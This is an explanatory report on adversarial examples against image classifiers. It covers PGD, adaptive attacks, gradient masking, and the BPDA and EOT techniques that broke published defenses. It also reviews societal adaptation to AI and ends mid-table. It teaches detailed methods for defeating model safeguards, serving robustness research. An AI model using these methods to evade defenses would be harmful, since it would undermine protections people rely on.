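# Why defenses against adversarial examples kept failing, and what that implies for society-wide protections against AI

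## Adversarial examples, fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

An adversarial example is an input to a machine learning model that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gives a wrong output. In the usual illustration, an image classifier, which is a model that labels pictures, correctly labels a photograph "panda". An attacker then changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier labels the photograph as some other animal. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also altered several ordinary photographs so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the day, labelled every one an ostrich.

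Because people use classifiers to filter spam and detect malware, the discovery raised a security problem and set off a search for defenses. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues reported in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that few attempted defenses had succeeded and that other researchers soon showed most papers proposing one to be wrong. Typically a defense did well in its authors' own tests and then failed against an attack designed for it. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests that the underlying weakness remains.

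This record may also matter outside image classification, for claims that screening, detection or hardened infrastructure will protect a whole society against AI systems or the people using them. Whether it does depends on how the defenses failed and why their tests missed the failures, which takes some vocabulary to explain.

### Why tiny changes are enough

"Slightly" needs a number before anyone can test a defense. Carlini and colleagues write the definition as a condition. Take a natural input x and an altered version x′. The altered version counts as an adversarial example if the model gets it wrong and

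$$D(x, x') \le \varepsilon$$

where D is some measure of the difference between the two inputs and ε (epsilon) is the limit. For images, a common choice of D is the largest change to any single pixel. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran most of their tests at ε = 0.031, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. That is about eight steps on the 256-step scale in which ordinary image files store brightness. Another common measure is the straight-line distance between the two images, which allows a large change to a few pixels if the rest stay put.

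The ε definition covers only part of the problem. In the slides for their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues compared it with a broader definition, "inputs specifically crafted to fool a neural network". They noted that the broad definition is correct but hard to formalize, while the ε definition is easy to formalize but incomplete. A malware author, for instance, needs the altered program to keep doing its damage but has no reason to keep the changes small. Carlini and colleagues still defend the ε definition, arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

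In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained, using only addition, why a change of 0.031 per pixel can be enough to turn one label into another. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. The label is "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" if it is below. For example, a picture might have 1,000 pixels, with every weight either +0.05 or −0.05, and a score of 1.2, which makes its label "cat".

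The attacker darkens every positively weighted pixel by 0.031 and brightens every negatively weighted pixel by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.031 × 0.05 = 0.00155, about a thousandth of what the attacker needs, but the 1,000 changes together lower it by 1.55. The new score is −0.35, so the label is "dog".

In general, the shift is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. It therefore grows with the size of the picture, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. Random noise of the same strength has much less effect. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.05 instead of 1.55.

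Real classifiers show the same contrast. Szegedy and colleagues tested a classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. When they added so much random noise that a person could hardly read the digits, the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as strong reduced that to 0%. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. The error rate rose to 99% when they changed every pixel's value by 0.25 in the worst direction for the model, although people could still read the digits.

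The arithmetic is exact for a linear classifier, but it is at best a partial account of the deep neural networks used in practice. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation on trained networks and found that their output bends more along the attacker's direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind that explanation. Many negligible changes can still add up in a deep network if an attacker deliberately chooses the direction of each one.

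### The gradient, and how an attack searches

With a linear classifier, the attacker can tell from the weights whether to brighten or darken each pixel. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, so the attacker computes the gradient of the loss instead. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is for a given picture and its true label. The gradient has one entry per pixel, which gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Developers also compute gradients to train networks, but they adjust the network to lower the loss, whereas the attacker leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the picture to raise the loss.

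The cheapest attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues called the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. That works well if the loss behaves like a straight line over the whole distance. Often it does not, and the gradient at the original picture is a poor guide to what lies a little further on. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each one. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it goes like this:

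1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel is now further than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit. (This is the projection.)
5. Go back to step 2 and continue until the loss stops rising. Then, if time allows, start again from another random point.

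As a formula, where Π stands for setting stray pixels back to the limit, θ for the network's parameters and y for the true label, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

If a pixel starts at its original brightness of 0.500 and the gradient keeps pointing up, steps of 0.010 take it to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530. The next step would take it to 0.540, but the total change is limited to 0.031, so the projection sets it to 0.531.

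Such a search is not guaranteed to find the worst picture within the limit, but Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think it usually comes close. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were close together, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they granted that there might be isolated points with higher loss that such attacks would not find. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

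But PGD depends on the gradient. If a defense stops the network's gradients from guiding the search, the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist within the limit. Researchers call this gradient masking.

This is why a good test result is harder to interpret here than in most of machine learning. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. A successful attack sets an upper bound on robust accuracy. When an attack fails, the defense may be good or the attack may be weak, and the measured robust accuracy is the same either way. Testing on random inputs does not help much. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have just under a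 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for one.

### Threat models

A claim that a defense is "robust" is meaningful only if it specifies a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

An attacker may want any wrong label or one particular label. Researchers call the second a targeted attack, and it is harder. In malware detection, attackers want malicious programs to look harmless, since nobody gains much from the reverse. In most of this literature, the attacker may change the input by at most ε. Without a limit, the attacker could simply replace the panda with a picture of a dog. An attack that exceeds the limit therefore does not count against the defense. If a defense is claimed to be robust up to ε = 0.031, a critic has to break it with changes no larger than 0.031.

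Attackers are usually assumed to have either white-box or black-box access. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and the defense, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, but can still train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the result transfers. Adversarial examples often do carry over from one model to another. When Szegedy and colleagues tested examples built against one digit classifier on other classifiers, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

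Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing as the rule. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a defense that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box attacks, but the reverse is not necessarily true. They also adopt a long-standing principle from cryptography, that designers should assume the attacker knows how the system works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. Limiting the attacker's computing time doesn't make sense either. Athalye and colleagues observe that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

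### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A test of a new defense can be close to worthless, even with a sensible threat model and white-box access for the attacker, if the tester only runs PGD with its usual settings. The tester would have run the same attack against any other defense, and so has not used the access to tailor the attack to this one.

That is a fixed attack, meaning one that the tester chooses without regard to the defense under test. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is final, using knowledge of that defense and restricted only by the threat model. Because the attack has to come after the final defense, any later change to the defense calls for a new adaptive attack. Strength does not make an attack adaptive, so even one with thousands of steps is fixed if the person running it never asked how this particular defense might make it fail.

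Carlini and colleagues say that a test against non-adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility". Existing attacks and their settings were developed against existing defenses, and may well work poorly against a new one for reasons unrelated to its merit. The tester has to work out what attack could defeat the new defense and then build that attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) add in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that nobody can automate this work, since each defense requires its own tuning.

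People still ignore this old advice. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers malicious instructions hidden in material that Google's Gemini models read, notes that many academic evaluations of defenses against such instructions rely on non-adaptive attacks. Authors use the terms slightly differently. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) calls an attack "adapted" if someone has configured it for a given defense, and "adaptive" only if it adjusts itself while it runs. This report uses "adaptive" in the wider sense, for any attack that someone has designed for the defense at hand.

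### How to score several attacks

A careful tester will try more than one attack and then has to combine the results. One way of combining them looks reasonable but is wrong.

Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly when nobody interferes. Attack A makes it misclassify only images 1 to 5, and attack B makes it misclassify only images 6 to 10.

| | Images 1–5 | Images 6–10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
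| Attack A on every image | wrong | right | 50% |
| Attack B on every image | right | wrong | 50% |
| The better attack for each image | wrong | wrong | 0% |

If two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the images, a paper that measures accuracy under each attack separately and reports the lowest figure will claim 50% robust accuracy. But no threat model requires the attacker to use the same attack on every image. A white-box attacker can run both attacks on a private copy of the model and submit whichever result works, which reduces the model's accuracy to 0%.

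Write f(a(x)) for the outcome when attack a alters image x, with 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The misleading score averages over the images first and then takes the worst attack:

$$\min_{a}\ \mathrm{mean}_{x}\ f(a(x)) = 0.5$$

The score that Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues recommend takes the worst attack for each image first and then averages:

$$\mathrm{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a}\ f(a(x)) = 0$$

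The per-image score can never be higher than the score against the strongest single attack, because an attacker who can choose a different attack for each image can also use that one attack on all of them. The gap is often small, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, since one strong attack usually accounts for most of the defense's failures. It grows when different attacks fail for different reasons.

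### Ten detectors in 2017

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) was the first large demonstration of what adaptive attacks do to published defenses. By then researchers had had little success in getting models to label adversarial examples correctly, and several groups had turned to detecting and rejecting the altered inputs, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers, mainly on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

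The tests covered three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and builds adversarial examples against the classifier alone, which makes this a fixed attack. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in use and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have its parameters or the exact training data, so it has to train a substitute. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector and all its parameters and tries to fool the classifier and detector together.

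Their attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, so most of the results are measures of distortion, the distance between the original picture and the altered one. If a defense works, the attacker should need a visibly larger distortion. To make the attack adaptive, they changed the quantity that the search minimizes so that it was low only when both the classifier gave the wrong label and the detector let the picture through.

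Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than previously believed. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. The table shows some individual results.

| Detector | Data | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
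| Retrain the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | Flags 98.5% | Succeeds every time; distortion rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | Flags 81%, and 28% of normal images | Evades it; distortion rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Compare the picture's inner representation with the training data | MNIST | Flags the attacks | Evades it; distortion rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
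| Run the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and flag unstable answers | MNIST | Flags 75% | Succeeds 98% of the time; distortion rises from 2.05 to 3.68 |
| Blur the picture first | MNIST | Undoes 80% of the weaker examples | No increase in distortion |

The extra-class detector proposed by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues shows the pattern most clearly. It detected 98.5% of adversarial examples built against the original network. When the attacker ran the same search against the retrained network instead, the attack succeeded every time, with 10% more distortion. An attacker with only a substitute model still succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as against an undefended classifier, and again with only slightly more distortion.

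Another of the ten detectors passed a fair test because of a quirk of the data set and of the attacks then in use. It relied on a real statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the borders of the images. The makers of MNIST centred each digit in a larger black frame, so the outer pixels of a natural image are nearly always exactly zero, while the usual attacks leave faint marks there. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such frame. On MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could confine the changes to the components of the image that it did not check.

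The detector that switches off random parts of the network held up best and is the most instructive about adaptive testing. The first adaptive attack on it used the method that had worked on earlier detectors, but it failed, and the detector still flagged 60% of the altered pictures. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped there, they would have reported a partial success for the defense. Instead, they found that their formula gave the search for altered pictures no useful direction, and they replaced it with one that averaged over many random versions of the network. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times as much distortion as an attack on an undefended network, though people still could not see the change. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

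The evidence is limited because the images are tiny by the standards of real applications, and because seven of the ten detectors had no published code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them from the papers. Other researchers also began to cite their zero-knowledge tests as a precedent for testing only against attackers who are unaware of the defense. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues wrote that he and Wagner regretted not making the purpose of those tests explicit, which was only to show that some defenses failed even against such attackers.

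### Society-wide protections

The defenses discussed so far all sit inside a model or directly in front of one. A society-wide protection is a measure outside the AI model that reduces the harm a given AI capability can do. Putting such measures in place is called societal hardening or societal adaptation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which develops the idea most fully, defines adaptation as reducing the harm that society can expect from an AI capability once that capability exists and has spread to a certain extent. This definition treats what AI systems can do and who has them as fixed, so it excludes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and restricting who may use it. The paper compares this to the distinction in climate policy between cutting emissions and building for a warmer climate.

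They want such measures because controlling the models themselves gets harder as the models get cheaper. They cite estimates that training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build capable systems, some will leave the safeguards off.

Bernardi and colleagues sort the measures by which step on the path to harm they interrupt. First, someone uses an AI system in a harmful way. That use then causes some initial harm, which leads to wider damage. Their running example is a criminal who tries to obtain an arms manufacturer's secrets by using AI to write spear-phishing messages, which are emails tailored to particular employees.

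- **Avoid:** make the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. The company can make the names and contact details of its staff difficult to find.
- **Defend:** accept that the attempt will happen and lower its chance of success. The company can install tools that warn staff about suspicious emails.
- **Remedy:** accept that the attempt will sometimes succeed and limit the damage that follows. The company can keep some false and misleading documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them.

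They apply the same scheme to election manipulation, attacks on critical infrastructure and the gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. The measures range from tools that detect AI-generated content to plans for rapid repair and, in extreme cases, rerunning an election. They offer these as aids to brainstorming and make no claim about how well any of them would work.

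## Obfuscated gradients and the defenses of 2018

By early 2018 researchers routinely tested new defenses against iterative attacks such as PGD, and several groups reported high robust accuracy even when the attacker had white-box access. Athalye and colleagues found that most of these defenses had disrupted the gradient that PGD follows without removing the adversarial examples.

This is gradient masking. Researchers already knew that training can produce a network whose gradients point the wrong way, and that this is an incomplete defense. Athalye and colleagues reserve the term obfuscated gradients for masking that results from the defense's design, whether or not the designer intended it.

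### How an attack can fail while the weakness remains

The linear classifier from the previous section takes 1,000 pixels, has weights of +0.05 or −0.05, and labels a picture "cat" because the picture scores 1.2. A defender might add a cleaning step that rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.02 before classification, hoping to remove small malicious changes.

Suppose a tester runs PGD against the combination. Pixels at 0.503 and 0.504 both round to 0.50, so a tiny change to the pixel doesn't affect the score, and the gradient for that pixel is zero. The same is true of practically every other pixel. PGD moves each pixel in the direction of the gradient's sign, but zero has no direction, so the attack never leaves its starting point and the tester records a success for the defense.

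Yet the old attack still works. If the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.031 against its weight, as before, rounding turns each shift into either 0.02 or 0.04. The average shift is still 0.031 as long as the original brightness values are spread evenly between the rounding steps, so the score falls by about 1.55, to roughly −0.35, and the label changes to "dog". Almost the only effect of the rounding step was to keep PGD from finding the right direction.

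### Shattered gradients

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defense can spoil a gradient. One is to shatter it, which happens when the defense contains a non-differentiable or numerically unstable step that makes the gradient nonexistent or wrong. Rounding is the simplest example.

Guo and colleagues built a defense of this kind for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tried five ways of cleaning a picture before classification:

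- cropping and rescaling it
- reducing the number of brightness levels
- compressing it as a JPEG file
- deleting random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly
- rebuilding the whole picture from small patches of clean photographs

Most of these contain steps that block an ordinary gradient computation.

Attackers can get around this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs from the picture to the output, and the backward pass runs from the loss to the pixels, multiplying the slopes of the steps. With BPDA, the attacker leaves the forward pass unchanged and so always sees the defended model's real output. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the troublesome step with a smooth one that does roughly the same thing.

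A cleaning step g usually returns a picture close to the one it received. The easiest replacement is therefore the identity, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. If f is the classifier, the gradient at a picture x̂ becomes

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned picture, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned picture. In the rounding example, this method recovers the classifier's weights exactly, and PGD then finds the change that turns "cat" into "dog".

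With a real defense, each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The attacker must also keep the smooth replacement out of the forward pass, because using it there means searching for weaknesses in a different model from the one deployed. When Athalye and colleagues used the replacement on both passes, their attack became completely ineffective against one of the 2018 defenses and many times less effective against another.

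### Thermometer encoding in detail

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, set out to remove what Goodfellow, one of their number, had earlier identified as the cause of adversarial examples, namely that networks behave too much like linear functions. They replaced each colour value of a pixel with a row of ones and zeros, which fills up from the left as the value rises, like mercury passing the marks on a thermometer. With l levels, entry k of the row is

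$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row is the same at 0.69, but at 0.71 the seventh entry changes to 1. Because the encoding is flat between levels and jumps at each one, it shatters the gradient just as rounding does.

Ordinary PGD cannot run on such inputs, so Buckman and colleagues built their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent, which searches over the encoded values. They also used it for adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacks recomputed against it as it learns. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy against this attack. With adversarial training added, Buckman and colleagues reported 79.16%, compared with a previous best of 50.00% under the strongest known white-box attack.

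To apply BPDA, Athalye and colleagues needed a smooth function that resembles the encoding. They used

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1)$$

For the value 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding every entry up restores 1111110000. (The paper's formula rounds down, evidently by mistake, since that would turn all ten entries into zeros.) Before rounding, the first six entries rise and fall with the pixel value, so the backward pass produces a usable gradient.

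| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell to 1% even at half the limit, no measurable improvement over an ordinary network. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy in the same study, so adding the encoding (second row) lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the comparatively weak attack that Buckman and colleagues used in training, because a network trained only on weak attacks does not learn to withstand stronger ones.

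The original tests already showed that the white-box attack was too weak to measure robustness accurately. Buckman and colleagues had also built adversarial examples on a separate, adversarially trained network without the encoding and tested them on the encoded one. This black-box attack reduced accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% that remained under the white-box attack. A white-box attacker can use the same examples, so robust accuracy under the paper's threat model was at most 67%.

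### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses make random choices each time they classify a picture. Xie and colleagues proposed one for ImageNet that enlarges a 299-by-299-pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 by 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a 331-by-331-pixel frame. That allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. An attacker knows how the defense makes its choice but not which combination it will use next.

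A gradient computed for one random choice can mislead the attacker about the others. Suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the loss with an average slope of 0.01 over all choices, but the slope varies between choices with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the variation follows a bell curve, a single gradient has the right sign only about 58% of the time. Averaging 25 gradients gives the right sign 84% of the time, and averaging 100 gives it 98% of the time.

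Expectation over transformation, or EOT, is the name for this averaging. The attacker no longer tries to fool the classifier f under one particular transformation t and instead raises the average loss over the whole distribution T from which the defense draws. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so

$$\nabla_x\, \underset{t \sim T}{\mathrm{mean}}\; L(\theta, t(x), y) \;=\; \underset{t \sim T}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \nabla_x L(\theta, t(x), y) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(\theta, t_i(x), y)$$

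where L is the loss, as in the formula for PGD, and the attacker draws n fresh transformations at every step. Carlini and Wagner had already needed averaging of this sort in 2017, against the detector that switches off random parts of the network.

Xie and colleagues had tried an attack that used a small, fixed set of patterns, which left the model with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". EOT does not need to try every pattern, because a sample at each step gives a good enough estimate. It reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted a success only if the model misclassified the altered picture ten times out of ten. They thought the earlier attack had overfitted, meaning that its changes worked for its fixed set of patterns but for few others.

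### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The third way to keep an attacker from using the gradient is to make the computation very long. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of successive steps, so a hundred steps that each have a slope of 0.9 shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 times its original size, and a hundred steps with a slope of 1.1 make it nearly 14,000 times larger.

Defenses run into this when they clean a picture with an optimization loop. Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, first trains a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into a picture resembling the training data. The defense then searches for the z whose generated picture is closest to the incoming one, and gives that generated picture to the classifier. The generator is meant to draw only natural-looking digits, so an adversarial pattern should disappear. To attack the whole system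 directly, an attacker has to differentiate through every step of the search.

Reparameterization avoids the loop. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), choosing h so that the cleaning step g leaves its outputs unchanged:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z$$

The attacker then searches over z and computes gradients through h alone. Against Defense-GAN the natural choice for h is the generator itself, since a perfect search would return a generated picture exactly as it was. Athalye and colleagues minimized

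$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated picture close to the original x. The second term falls as the classifier favors a wrong label more strongly, and the constant c sets the balance between the two.

On MNIST, this search always found an adversarial example, in under a minute per picture. The average distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. The generator could produce natural-looking digits that the classifier mislabeled, which removes the reason to expect the defense to work.

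The real Defense-GAN nevertheless resisted this attack because its search is imperfect. When given a picture that the generator had produced, it often returned a slightly different one, which was enough to defeat the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which left the defense at 55% accuracy, the only partial break in their study. The attack in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) also searches among the pictures that a generator can produce, and according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), it later broke Defense-GAN.

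PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, applies the same principle with a different generative model. It changes an incoming picture step by step, within the limit ε, into one to which the model assigns a higher probability. Its designers doubted that anyone could attack the whole system, because the gradients vanish and the attack would take too much computation. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with BPDA, which let them skip the long computation on the backward pass. A technique suited to one kind of obfuscation may therefore work on another.

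### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined every paper accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, that argued for robustness against white-box attackers without offering a proof. Nine papers qualified, after two with proofs and one that considered only black-box attackers were excluded. Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers' attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, within the threat model that each paper had set.

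| Defense | Data | Limit | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy after the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 50% alone, 80% with adversarial training | 0% alone, 30% with adversarial training |
| Input cleaning (Guo and colleagues) | ImageNet | Smallest whole-image distance tested | Over 60% for the best versions | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detection method | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | No accuracy claimed; the designers' adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
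| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | Tested only against one-step attacks | 0%, corrected in 2020 to 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | ImageNet | 0.031 per pixel | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005, whole-image distance | From 70% to over 95%, depending on the version | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | Claim stands | 47% |
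| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per pixel | 16% | 15% |

The rows are not a ranking, because CIFAR-10 is much harder than MNIST and much easier than ImageNet, and a limit on distance across the whole image is not comparable with a limit on each pixel. Athalye and colleagues also used targeted attacks on ImageNet, which are harder than untargeted ones. They did so because many ImageNet classes are so similar that confusing them means little, as when a model labels a German shepherd a Doberman. The last two rows are the defenses without obfuscated gradients, and both are forms of adversarial training.

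The detection method in the third row uses local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how a picture's distances to its nearest neighbours in the data are distributed. Ma and colleagues, who did not propose it as a defense, found that the measure was unusually high for adversarial examples. They also did what the critics ask for and ran an adaptive attack, designed to keep the measure low with no limit on distortion. They reported that the attack had a success rate of zero.

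Athalye and colleagues traced that result to the way the adaptive attack searched. At each step it moved the picture relative to its current neighbours, but the neighbours change as the picture moves, so the gradient did not point in the direction the attacker needed. They replaced it with a fixed attack that ignored the detector and made the classifier very confident in the wrong label. The detector passed 97% of those pictures as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones.

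### A correction, and the limits of the new techniques

The entry for stochastic activation pruning has a history of its own. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) introduced the method, which takes an already trained network and randomly sets some of the values inside it to zero. In each layer the defense makes r random draws, favouring large values, and keeps whatever it has drawn at least once. If a value makes up a share p of the layer's total, the chance that it survives is

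$$q = 1 - (1-p)^{r}$$

The defense then scales up the survivors to make up for the losses.

Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random runs and reported 0% accuracy. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) showed in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that this attack had been run on a faulty copy of the defense. Guneet Dhillon had designed the original, and Nicholas Carlini took sole responsibility for the faulty copy. The correct version classifies a picture many times and averages the outputs. Carlini had omitted the averaging, so he had to double the intended value of r to maintain accuracy on normal pictures.

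This made the defense much less random. For example, in a layer with only four values, the smallest of which has a 10% share, that smallest value survives 34% of the time with the prescribed four draws and 57% of the time with eight. The largest value, with a 40% share, survives 87% of the time with four draws and 98% of the time with eight.

The 2018 attack no longer worked against the correct version. Even after 10,000 steps, it produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time. To check for masking, Dhillon and Carlini built adversarial examples on the network without pruning, and 70% of them fooled the defended network. The gradients from the unpruned network were evidently useful, so they ran the forward pass with pruning and the backward pass without it. This attack, a form of BPDA, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

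The conclusion about the defense did not change, but for two years it had been based on an invalid test. Dhillon and Carlini say they could find the error only because both papers had released their code. When the 2018 study appeared, complete code was available for four of the nine defenses it examined.

They also warn that BPDA, which deliberately uses an incorrect gradient, often makes an attack weaker unless the attacker is very careful. This can make a defense look stronger than it is, as it did with Barrage of Random Transforms, which Raff and colleagues published in 2019 and designed with both EOT and BPDA in mind. The defense applies a random sequence of transformations chosen from a set of 25, which allows more than six million sequences of five alone. They attacked it with both techniques, and it appeared to hold up well. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy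 Machine Learning*, still counted it among the best defenses.

By then *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) had already undercut that assessment. The BPDA attack in the original tests relied on small networks trained to imitate each transformation. It was far weaker than an attack that used exact gradients wherever they existed, and weaker even than one that treated every transformation as the identity. One possible reason is that the imitating networks were trained on unaltered images but, during the attack, received images that earlier transformations had changed. The defense was less robust than its designers had thought, even though they had tested it with the techniques that broke the defenses of 2018. Tramèr and colleagues found similar problems in thirteen other defenses.

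### Five warning signs

Masking often arises by accident, so Athalye and colleagues listed five kinds of test result that suggest it. A properly working attack should not produce any of them.

1. *A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.* An iterative attack can take smaller steps and correct its course, so with white-box access it should be at least as strong. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
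2. *A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.* White-box access only adds to an attacker's options, so if it makes the attack worse, the gradient is misleading. Thermometer encoding and stochastic activation pruning both showed this sign.
3. *An attack with no limit on distortion succeeds less than 100% of the time.* No classifier can withstand an attacker who is free to swap the whole picture. When the designers of Defense-GAN ran one, it succeeded less than 5% of the time against their strongest version.
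4. *Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses.* Most random changes cancel one another out, as the earlier example with the coin tosses showed. If 100,000 random tries within the limit beat a directed search, the search has lost its direction.
5. *Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.* Every change allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one, and there are many new ones besides. The success rate should climb clearly. If it stays flat, the attack is not using the extra room.

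These checks take little effort, and most need only attacks that a tester would run anyway. Mądry and colleagues had carried out all five for adversarial training. But finding none of the signs does not prove that an attack is working well, and Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not cover every case of masking.

Many later authors still treated the absence of the five signs as evidence that their defense did not depend on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) cite eight such papers in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They tested one of these defenses, parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or inner values. During adversarial training, the network learns how strong the noise should be. The paper that introduced this defense had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

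Popovic and colleagues trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise, using adversarial training for all of them. They then attacked the noisy networks with ordinary PGD and with PGD that averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, as in EOT. These are the results for the default version of the defense:

| Limit per pixel | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
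| 2/255 (about 0.008) | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
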